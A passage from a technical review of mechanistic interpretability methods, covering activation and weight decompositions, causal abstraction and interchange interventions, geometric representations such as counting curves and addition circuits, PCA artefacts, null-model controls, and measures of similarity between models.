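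Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

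*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains the move by Anthropic's interpretability team towards coarser descriptions. The team used to focus on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into components. In December 2026 it reported a shift towards work that could help AI safety within about 18 months, and towards research that would "characterize model cognition at different levels of abstraction". One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output is less informative.

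### What activations alone cannot determine

Sparse dictionaries and natural language autoencoders learn by reconstructing activations. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argued that this can reveal the structure of the activations without revealing the units the network computes with. For example, suppose two networks produce the same seven weekday points on a circle. In the first, the next layer has one neuron for each day, with a threshold that only that day exceeds. In the second, the next layer rotates the circle by four days and uses both coordinates. A method that takes only the points as input must return the same units for both networks, even though the first computes with separate days and the second with the plane containing the circle.

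The argument applies differently to different methods. RelP and the Jacobian lens take gradients through the later layers, so they would give different results for the two networks. Interventions can also distinguish the two networks.

Bushnaq and others proposed decomposing the network's weights instead of its activations. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

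W = Σ_c p_c q_cᵀ, so that Wx = Σ_c p_c (q_c · x).

Each component reads one direction, q_c, and writes one direction, p_c. For every input, a small trained network gives each component an importance between 0 and 1. Training then sets the component's strength to a random value between its importance and 1, and penalises any change in the output. If a component has importance 0, the output must stay the same at any strength from 0 to 1. A second penalty keeps the total importance low, so that each input needs few components. The first network in the weekday example should yield seven components, with one needed for each day, and the second should yield two that are both needed for nearly every day.

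A neuron is already a component of this kind, because the matrix that follows the neurons is a sum with one term for each neuron, its fixed output vector. Parameter decomposition can combine neurons or divide their work differently, but the training is difficult. Bushnaq and colleagues tested their method on small networks with known mechanisms. Linsefors cites a later decomposition of a language model that had fewer active MLP components than there were neurons. This is some evidence against heavy superposition among neurons, though the components may not match individual neurons.

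### Choosing between the units

Each unit keeps different information about a network and has different costs.

| Unit | What it preserves | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | The exact output of each MLP layer, if all are kept | No training, but very long descriptions | Attention, and patterns spread over many neurons |
| Dictionary atoms | Much of an activation's variance | Training for each layer and dictionary size | The reconstruction error, and curves split among atoms |
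| Lens words | The average effect on later output | One matrix per layer | Effects that vary with context, and concepts without a token |
| Sentences | Themes and relations between concepts | Training two language models, then generating text for each activation | Fine detail, and the reliability of single claims |
| Parameter components | The weights, up to a small error | Training on the network's computation as a whole | A ready-made meaning for each component |

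For the weekday questions, a word from the lens could be enough to identify the answer the model is about to give, but telling whether an activation lies a third or half of the way from Tuesday to Wednesday requires coordinates. A sentence could state that the model is counting days, but the reconstruction could capture 60 to 80% of the total variance and still lack the weekday loop. Finding the step that turns "Monday" and "four" into "Friday" requires examining neurons or weight components, along with the attention that brings the two words to the same position.

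The choice of unit also matters for unusual inputs. In response to the neuron results, testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of interpretability is to predict what models will do in new situations. A neuron's formula is the same for every input, but its description comes from the texts that researchers have examined. If a rare prompt activates the neuron for a different reason, the description may be wrong even though the formula still gives the right value.

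## Testing a high-level description by intervention

We can test a description of a network by changing the network's activations while it runs. If part of an activation represents the month in a question, replacing that part with the corresponding part for another month should change the answer in a way we can predict.

### Causal abstraction

The theory behind such tests is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The low-level model L is the network, with its activations as variables. The high-level model H is a proposed algorithm with far fewer variables. One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another, ω, translates interventions. The algorithm is a faithful account of the network if

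τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every allowed intervention i. L_i is the network with the intervention in place, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm.

Suppose an algorithm checks whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. One of its variables, B₁, records whether the first two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal. In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the inputs are equal, and otherwise exactly one is positive, so together they represent B₁. Setting both to zero should make the network behave as if the first pair matched, whatever the inputs were. In a network trained on this task, no grouping of neurons matched the algorithm, but groups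 of coordinates did after rotating the layer's axes.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. For that, each variable needs its own block of low-level variables, as B₁ has its two neurons. Researchers also need to have an algorithm already before they can test it with causal abstraction, whereas renormalisation is a way of looking for a coarse description.

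### Swapping one month for another

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months. A simple algorithm for these questions has three variables: the starting month, the offset and the answer. Consider two questions:

- The original question is "What month is two months after April?", and its answer is June.
- The source question is "What month is six months after October?", and its answer is April.

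An interchange intervention runs the model on an original question, such as "What month is two months after April?", and a source question, such as "What month is six months after October?" It then copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds the starting month from the source run into the original run. If the proposed algorithm is correct, the model will now compute two months after October and answer "December". If the copied part did nothing, the model would still give the original answer, "June", and if it contained everything about the source question, the model would give the source answer, "April". The same two questions can also test the offset. Copying the part that supposedly holds the offset should make the model compute six months after April and answer "October".

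Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a way to find the part to copy. It looks for a subspace of k dimensions, described by a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular and have length one. If h_o is the original activation and h_c the source activation, the swap is

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o).

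For example, if the swap uses a single direction r = (0.6, 0.8), with h_o = (3, 1) and h_c = (1, 5), the dot products with r are 2.6 and 4.6, so the swap adds 2r to h_o and gives (4.2, 2.6). This point has the source's value of 4.6 along r and keeps the original's value of 1.8 along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts R by gradient descent to make the predicted answers as probable as possible after the swaps. Researchers then measure accuracy on pairs of questions that were not used to fit R.

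### A curve that counts characters

To continue a document whose lines have a limited width, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word will not fit. It receives only tokens, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model adapted to every width by the third line.

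Averaging the layer-2 residual stream over all tokens at each character count from 1 to 150 gives points along a twisting curve. Six principal components account for 95% of the variance in these averages, so the curve has an intrinsic dimension of one and an embedding dimension of about six. Ten dictionary atoms cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters. A linear regression after layer 1 also predicts the count well (R² = 0.985), so a good linear fit does not mean that the representation is a straight line.

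A straight line would be a poor way to store 150 counts. To keep neighbouring counts distinguishable, the vectors for high counts would have to be very long, and the rescaling before each operation would push them back together. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would avoid this but take up 150 dimensions. A rippling curve is a compromise. As an idealised example, spread the counts evenly around a closed loop, and give the count at angle θ the coordinates

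√0.2 · (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ).

Every vector has length one. On a flat circle of radius one, neighbouring counts would be 0.042 apart, but here they are 0.059 apart, because the last two coordinates go around twice as fast. The extra resolution has a side effect. The dot product of two counts separated by an angle φ is

0.2 (1 + 2 cos φ + 2 cos 2φ),

which falls from 1 to 0 at 72 degrees, reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees and rises again to 0.2 on the far side of the loop. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern, which they call ringing, in the model. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, those further apart have negative cosines, and those further still have positive ones.

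Having several dimensions also lets the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head does this with a dot product between a query from the current token, which contains the count i, and a key from an earlier line break, which contains the width w. If both lay on a single line, the dot product would be proportional to i × w. It would grow steadily with the count and have no peak where the two nearly match. On a circle with an angle of α per character, a head can rotate the queries forward by ε characters, so that the dot product becomes

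cos(α(i + ε − w)).

This is largest when exactly ε characters are left.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work like this. In the residual stream, the vectors for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After one head's query and key matrices act on them, the cosine is close to 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer produces almost no alignment. The model uses several of these heads with different offsets, because a single head gives similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters are left. Their combined output traces a two-dimensional curve that separates these cases.

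Interventions support the claim that the model uses the curve. Deleting the count subspace at one early layer seriously harmed predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a more precise experiment on a line of 42 characters, the researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. Changing only the six main components changed whether the model broke the line. However, this experiment used a single prompt, and it tested the position on the curve, not the rotation. The main evidence for the rotation is the heads' weights.

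Another experiment tested the heads. In listings of code changes, some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to the marker "@@" instead. Gurnee and colleagues predicted that this marker would also disturb the count in ordinary prose. Inserting it without changing the length of the line disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect. The few with a strong effect were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous line break tended to have larger effects. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the researchers used it to predict an error that nobody would have expected from the task alone.

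### Comparing numbers along one direction

A curve can also be present when a computation needs only one direction. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The activations for the first number lie on a visible curve at layer 13. Using DAS, they found a single direction along which the activation rises roughly with the logarithm of the number. Swapping only the component along this direction changed the answer as predicted in 94% of new cases.

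In one swap, the original numbers were 12 and 61 and the source numbers were 99 and 61. After the swap, the model answered "12", not "99". The swap made the model treat the first number as the larger one, so it gave the original number in that position. A swap therefore succeeds if the model picks the position that held the larger number in the source.

Hindupur and colleagues traced the comparison through four steps:

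1. An attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number, y₁, to the position of the second number, where it lies along a direction v₁.
2. The residual stream there already holds the size of the second number, y₂, along a nearly perpendicular direction v₂. The sum is a point in a shared plane, v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂), where f₁ and f₂ convert the numbers to coordinates.
3. Six neurons in layer 14 respond to limited regions of the plane. Some compare the two numbers only within a certain range.
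4. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into a comparison that works over the whole range, and the result lies along a single direction.

When the researchers swapped the coordinates in the plane but held these twelve neurons at their original values, the swap lost much of its effect.

One direction per number is enough because the answer depends only on which number is larger. If f₁ and f₂ were the same increasing function f, y₁ would be larger exactly when f(y₁) − f(y₂) is positive, which a linear readout of the plane can check. The line-breaking heads, by contrast, multiply two vectors and need the product to peak where the count is just below the width, which two points on a line cannot provide.

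These experiments show that intervening on the plane is sufficient to change the answer. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that the plane is necessary, since the model may be able to reach the same result in other ways. A successful swap along one direction also does not prove that the rest of the curve has no effect. A direct test would swap everything except that direction and check whether the answer stays the same.

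DAS can also overfit. With 16 training examples, one search reached 100% accuracy on those examples but only 69% on new ones, so the final searches used 128 examples. With three numbers, some swaps almost never changed the answer, so Hindupur and colleagues had to measure smaller shifts in the model's scores. Those shifts suggest that the model records, at each later number, whether that number is the largest so far.

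### Circles for numbers, not for months

Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find where Llama combines the starting month and the offset. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap either one with over 95% accuracy. Just after this MLP, accuracy for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping the answer began to work.

If the model found the answer by moving around the circle of months, that circle should be present where the addition happens. The circle is present at the token that names the starting month, but at the last token Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The addition step therefore does not seem to use the model's circle of months, even though manifold steering along the months loop at layer 28 changes the answer.

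Copying the relevant subspace at layer 18 from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, made it answer "14" in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered the addition problem with a month.

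The sum lies on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4 = 22, the angles on the circles of period 5 and period 10 both correspond to 2. All of these periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle, which may be why the model sometimes confuses them.

A group of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18, does most of the addition. They fall into clusters, one for each period, and the outputs of a cluster add up to a vector that points to the correct angle on its circle. In about 17 of the 28, the gate depends on one of the two inputs and the neuron's other factor depends on the other, so their product detects a particular combination of inputs. For example, one neuron's gate opens when the hour in a question about time is a multiple of five, and its other factor responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of five.

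Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes the mechanism as a general-purpose addition module, and the model does use the same neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. But the evidence comes from one model, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how later layers turn the sum 14 into February.

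Kumar and colleagues estimate more broadly how often models use the shapes that researchers find. Besides checking whether each shape belonged to its concept, they removed the shape's directions at the equals sign. This lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing. Removing the whole subspace in which the concept was readable lowered it by 12.6 points.

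Only about 42% of the shapes had an effect above the threshold, which was a change in the correct answer's score 0.5 greater than random subspaces produced. The share was almost the same for shapes that belonged to the concept and for shapes that came from a related one. Only 46 combinations passed every test. That number depends heavily on the strict rules for passing, and a shape that has no effect at the equals sign could still matter at another token. Still, the results suggest that finding a shape is not enough to conclude that the model uses it.

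### Can a flexible map align anything?

DAS finds subspaces, so it assumes that the network stores each variable linearly. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. We could first transform a layer's activations with any invertible function φ, swap some of the resulting coordinates and then undo the transformation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, if φ can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. Their theorem covers swaps between activations that come from real inputs, and it has four further assumptions:

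- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

φ can act as a lookup table. Since every input has its own activation, φ can identify the two inputs involved in a swap, compute the algorithm's answer and output an activation that makes the network produce that answer. φ then does the computation, and the later layers of the network only read out the result.

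This also happens in practice. One task asks for the missing name in sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm being tested first works out the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, Sutter and colleagues achieved almost perfect interchange accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear map, accuracy was close to perfect only in the fully trained model. A powerful nonlinear map can therefore find variables that the network doesn't have, but a linear map can miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly.

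One reply is that the theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested this with names that did not appear in the training sentences, and the nonlinear map failed. Testing for generalisation is therefore a useful safeguard, but their maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so the test set has to differ from the training set in a way that a lookup table could not handle.

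Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps we allow, and they suggest judging this choice by how well it supports generalisation and prediction. In 2025 they knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store some variables nonlinearly. This is modest support for linear maps, because most of the searches they cite assumed linearity and would probably have missed a counterexample.

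### Illusions from linear swaps

Linear maps can mislead too. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described an illusion that can arise when researchers swap a subspace. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is −1 or +1 depending on some property of the input, but no later layer uses it. A second coordinate strongly affects the output but is zero on all ordinary inputs. Swapping the component along the direction halfway between them, r = (0.71, 0.71), from a source at (+1, 0) into an original at (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is no longer zero, so the output changes, and r looks like the direction in which the network represents the property, even though the network uses neither the first coordinate nor the connection between the two.

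Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can also extend into directions that later layers don't use. For example, the feature (1, 10) affects the output of the readout vector (1, 0), even though most of the feature's length lies in a direction that has no effect on the readout. A swap that involves such a direction is therefore not necessarily misleading.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) extend the original worry to pairs of directions that are both active in normal use. They call a feature parasitic if it joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can join the two whenever the groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with their spread, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

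One deliberately absurd test looked for a variable in Pythia 1B that makes a verb singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman". English has no such rule, but swaps made using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates had the effects expected if the model followed it. The same kind of map also yielded a "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, swapping the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The swaps often worked, but removing the two dimensions reduced the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop is strong evidence against the carry variable but not proof.

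*Parasite Features* also offers a way to distinguish genuine features from parasitic ones. The researchers moved activations to every part of the plane and recorded the output. For a genuine feature, such as whether a subject and its verb are singular or plural, ordinary inputs already lie in the region that produces their output. For the parasitic features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

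The number-comparison plane in Qwen passes this test. Hindupur and colleagues set its two coordinates to many different values, and the boundary at which the model's answer changed ran roughly parallel to the line that separates prompts with a larger first number from the rest. Different evidence supports the addition module in Llama. DAS searched for the module's subspaces separately in each task, so its training did not reward swaps from months into addition. Removing the 28 neurons also did severe damage, while removing the supposed carry variable did almost none.

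## Null models, artefacts and replication

Like interventions, plots can mislead. PCA turns almost any smoothly changing data into arches and waves, which researchers can mistake for something the network has learned.

### Arches and waves from smooth data

Imagine a random walk in a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps. Every step has the same length and a new random direction. If we run PCA on the points, the position along the k-th component after a fraction t of the walk is close to a multiple of

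cos(πkt),

and that component accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component moves steadily from one side to the other, while the second goes out and comes back. Since cos 2πt = 2cos²πt − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Together they account for 76% of the variance, although the walk had no overall direction.

Statisticians call such arches horseshoes. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They measured how often each pair of members disagreed, then used multidimensional scaling to place the members so that the distances between them matched these rates. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

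To explain this, they modelled a party as evenly spaced points x on a line from 0 to 1. With exact distances, the method returns a straight line. They replaced the distance |x − y| with 1 − e^(−|x−y|), which grows more slowly for distant pairs. The first two coordinates then became roughly proportional to

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)),

which trace a horseshoe.

Activations for years or temperatures can also form an arch in a PCA plot if neighbouring values have similar vectors and distant values are all about equally dissimilar. The arch is a real property of the cloud, because PCA only rotates the points before plotting them. But it follows from smoothness alone, so it is not evidence that the model's computation requires a curve.

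On a ring, the components are whole waves, as in the calculation for the weekday matrix. Su-Chan Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the same link for systems on a grid whose statistics are the same at every position. In neuroscience, such waves can be mistaken for rhythms in brain activity. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss a paper by Shinn on these "phantom oscillations" and warn that PCA picks out particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the explanation that seems most natural.

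### What the order of the days can show

A closed curve can be fitted through the seven weekday centroids in any of 360 possible orders, so the evidence for calendar structure is that the shortest round trip follows the calendar. If the centroids' positions were unrelated to the calendar, this would happen with a probability of 1 in 360, or about 0.3%. Checking 32 layers and reporting the best one raises this to as much as 9%. The twelve months have almost 20 million possible round trips, so searching through layers matters much less for them.

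The correct order still does not establish that the days form a ring, because an open path can pass the same test. Suppose the seven centroids were successive points of a random walk from Monday to Sunday, so that two days j steps apart were separated by a distance of √j. The round trip in calendar order would have length 6 + √6, or about 8.4, and every other order would be longer.

The distance from Sunday back to Monday distinguishes the random walk from an even ring. On the random walk it is 2.4 times the distance between other neighbouring days, while on the ring it is the same. Gupta and colleagues found no gap wider than 60 degrees between neighbouring days, which supports a ring.

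### What each control rules out

Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole analysis tests whether the method would produce the same shape from any data. When Shai and colleagues did this with their belief states, the fractal collapsed to a point. But shuffling also destroys smoothness, so any concept whose neighbouring values have similar activations will do better than its shuffled version, as would the random walk.

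Matched random data keep more of the original structure. For example, random points drawn with the same covariance as the activations have nearly the same principal components and participation ratio, so these quantities alone cannot distinguish the activations from the random points. For an ordered concept such as years, a better comparison is a random path that is as smooth as the path through the activations.

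Predicting values left out of the fit is a harder test. For example, we can fit a circle to six of the days and predict where Wednesday lies. The prediction is exact on an ideal ring, but on the random walk even the best guess, halfway between Tuesday and Thursday, misses by 0.71 of the distance between neighbouring days. Holding back only some of the sentences about Wednesday is a much weaker test, because seven separate averages, one per day, would predict those sentences as well as the circle does.

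Random local bases are useful for testing claims about how coordinates change across a layer. Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, divided about 200,000 activations from Llama 3.2 3B into 128 clusters and gave each one its own coordinates along 32 principal directions. One can translate between neighbouring clusters' coordinates either by fitting a map to the points near their border or by lining up their axes. Javidnia accumulated the disagreement between these two translations around closed loops of clusters. The accumulated disagreement averaged 0.55, where 0 is perfect agreement and a random rotation would score about 1.

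Replacing the local coordinates with random ones greatly changed the measurements, so the measurements depend on the coordinates fitted to the activations. But some of the disagreement is probably estimation error. After Javidnia removed the least reliable links between clusters, the average fell to 0.46, though only 17 of the 84 loops remained.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

None of these controls tests whether training produced the structure. Testing that requires repeating the analysis on an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on untrained versions of those models, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers with the same mean and variance.

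A language model wrote descriptions of 100 atoms from each dictionary, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the atom. For the largest model, atoms from the random networks scored about as well as atoms from the trained one. The gap was wider for small models. Reconstruction quality was also often similar between random and trained networks.

The likely reason is that a random network still gives a token similar vectors each time it occurs. A dictionary can therefore have an atom for "the" or "Tuesday", and such an atom is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell to around chance.

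Atoms in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. High average description scores are thus poor evidence that a dictionary has found learned concepts, but this doesn't mean that all the atoms of a trained network are trivial. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess games in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

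The peak in dimension in the middle layers of language models holds up better against this control, since Cheng and colleagues found no peak in untrained models.

### A screen of 141 hypotheses

The choice of null model can decide whether a result looks significant. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) had an AI system propose and test 141 hypotheses about scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. The data came from immune tissue and two lung datasets. The main null models were:

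- Shuffle each coordinate separately across genes, which destroys the relations between coordinates.
- Shuffle the labels for which genes regulate which others.
- Link each gene to its nearest neighbours, then rewire the links at random while keeping the number of links per gene.
- Shuffle the regulation labels only among pairs of genes with similar numbers of links and similarly correlated activity.

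The gene vectors in scGPT had more loops, as measured by persistent homology, than vectors with shuffled coordinates. The difference was significant in 11 of 12 layers for one lung dataset and in all 12 for the other two datasets. None of 24 tests against a null model with rewired links was significant.

Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on which particular genes are neighbours. A more direct reading is that randomly rewired links between genes produce just as much loop structure, so the loops need no special explanation. But rewiring connects distant genes, which can easily create large loops, so this null may be too strict for some real loops to pass.

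A distance based on random walks between neighbouring genes gave a clearer example. It identified regulatory pairs slightly better than straight-line distance, by 0.017 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After matching for correlated activity, the gain fell to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three datasets. Much of the apparent regulatory signal therefore came from genes that are active in the same cells.

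About 40 of the 141 hypotheses had results in the expected direction, and roughly 27 passed their main null model. Fewer than 15 passed the strictest audit, which required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every null model. For comparison, a single test at the 5% level would pass about seven of 141 false hypotheses. The surviving results were concentrated in immune tissue.

### Measuring whether two models agree

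Another way to test a shape is to look for it in a second model. The coordinates of two models have no natural correspondence, so researchers compare how the models arrange the same inputs. Let X and Y hold the activations of two models for the same n inputs, with one row per input and every column centred on zero. Three measures for comparing X and Y are common.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is high if pairs of inputs with a large dot product in one model also have a large dot product in the other. In its linear form, it is

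CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Procrustes distance scales both clouds to the same overall size, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures what remains:

min_R ‖X − YR‖, over all rotations and reflections R.

Nearest-neighbour overlap finds each input's k nearest neighbours in both models and averages the share that the models have in common. It ignores how far away the neighbours are.

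*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that these measures can make unrelated models look similar. For two independent random clouds of n points with equal variance in all d dimensions, CKA averages about d/(n + d), which is 0.80 for 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 points. If the variance is uneven, the participation ratio replaces d, so the bias is usually smaller for real activations. Procrustes distance has a similar bias. With many more dimensions than points, the points in a random cloud are all about equally far apart, so a rotation can make two unrelated clouds nearly coincide.

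Nearest-neighbour overlap is much less affected. Its expected value for unrelated clouds is k/(n − 1) regardless of the number of dimensions, which is about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

A second bias comes from comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the best match. Two 32-layer models give 1,024 comparisons, and the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Deeper models can therefore seem more alike just because they have more layers.

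Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by shuffling which inputs correspond and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. If c is the 95th percentile of the resulting scores, a raw score s becomes (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c. For example, if c is 0.80, a raw CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.25.

### Evidence for and against convergence

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the hypothesis that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues retested it on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images.

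Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison changes two things at once, because nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores distances. It counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees share. A model's minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. After calibration, this overlap also generally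 increased with model capability.

However, the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. The increase is evidence of some agreement beyond single neighbourhoods, but part of it may repeat the earlier result.

You and colleagues then gave shared links less weight when their lengths differed, using

exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ),

where D_X and D_Y are the two lengths after rescaling. As they lowered τ, the similarity between models fell and its increase with capability flattened, for both local and global links. Part of this is unavoidable. At their middle setting, τ = 0.01, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to less than a ten-thousandth. Failing this test means only that distances do not match very precisely.

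Other evidence suggests some agreement about distances. In an analysis by Picozzi, distances between the last-layer activations of two language models had a rank correlation of 0.39 with distances in a vision model trained without language. Most of this association remained after controlling for how often words occur together. This is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' findings, because agreement can be above chance without increasing as models improve.

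The two gene models in Kendiukhov's study also shared much of their overall arrangement of genes. After alignment using the known gene pairs, distances between genes had a rank correlation of 0.75 across the models. But each of 19 methods for matching genes in one model to their counterparts in the other succeeded less than 1% of the time.

### Do similar outputs imply similar representations?

We might expect two models that give almost the same answers to have similar internal representations. The best results on this concern a language model's final vectors, from which it computes token scores, or logits. If two models have final vectors of the same dimension and give exactly the same probabilities for every input, an invertible linear map relates their final vectors, provided that these and the token vectors span the whole space.

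Real models only approximately agree. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, define a distance D whose square is the average squared difference between the two models' logits, after centring them for each input. They prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(mμ).

The mean canonical correlation measures how closely the two sets of vectors are linearly related, with 1 for a perfect relation. Here m is the number of dimensions, and μ is the variance of one model's logits along whichever of their m main directions has the least variance. The guarantee is weak when μ is close to zero.

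A small KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee in practice. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. This adds only about six millionths of a nat to the divergence, but the logits differ by 6.9. Nielsen and colleagues prove that KL does limit the distance if every probability is at least τ:

D² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL.

With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, as in Llama 3, τ can be at most 1/128,256. The factor in front of KL is then at least 71 million, so even a KL divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that D² is below about 71,000.

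Nielsen and colleagues also found the gap in experiments, where they trained small student networks to match either a teacher's probabilities, using KL divergence, or its logits. On a synthetic task, both kinds of student classified 99.9% of inputs correctly, but their mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 after KL training and 0.999 after logit training. On pictures of birds, a linear classifier could predict attributes such as crest colour from the activations of the teacher and the logit-trained students, but it did little better than chance on those of the KL-trained students.

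These results limit what we can infer from similar language models, since ordinary training also minimises a loss equivalent to KL. Two models can predict text equally well and still arrange their final vectors differently. The theorems do not cover the middle layers, where researchers found most of the curves and loops.

### Repeating published experiments

Repeating an experiment on the same model tests the analysis but cannot show that the result is general. An independent reproduction of Sarfati and colleagues' work on belief manifolds confirmed its main steering result in Llama 3.2 1B. Moving activations along the curve for the mean changed the model's predicted mean and left the predicted spread fairly steady, while moving them in a straight line widened the spread.

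In the reproduction, interpolating between readout vectors produced vectors that were clearly less similar to the trained ones than Sarfati and colleagues had reported, even when the reproduction used their code. The readout vectors were also less low-dimensional at the last layer, but this effect disappeared with a different training algorithm, so it came at least partly from the fitting method.

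### A checklist for geometric claims

1. Does the claim name the model, layer, token position and dataset, and how many alternatives the researchers tried?
2. Would an equally smooth random path, or random points with the same covariance, give the same picture?
3. Does the result disappear when the labels are shuffled and the whole analysis is repeated?
4. Is it absent, or much weaker, in an untrained network?
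5. Does the fitted shape predict values of the concept that the researchers left out, and does it do so better than a list of separate points?
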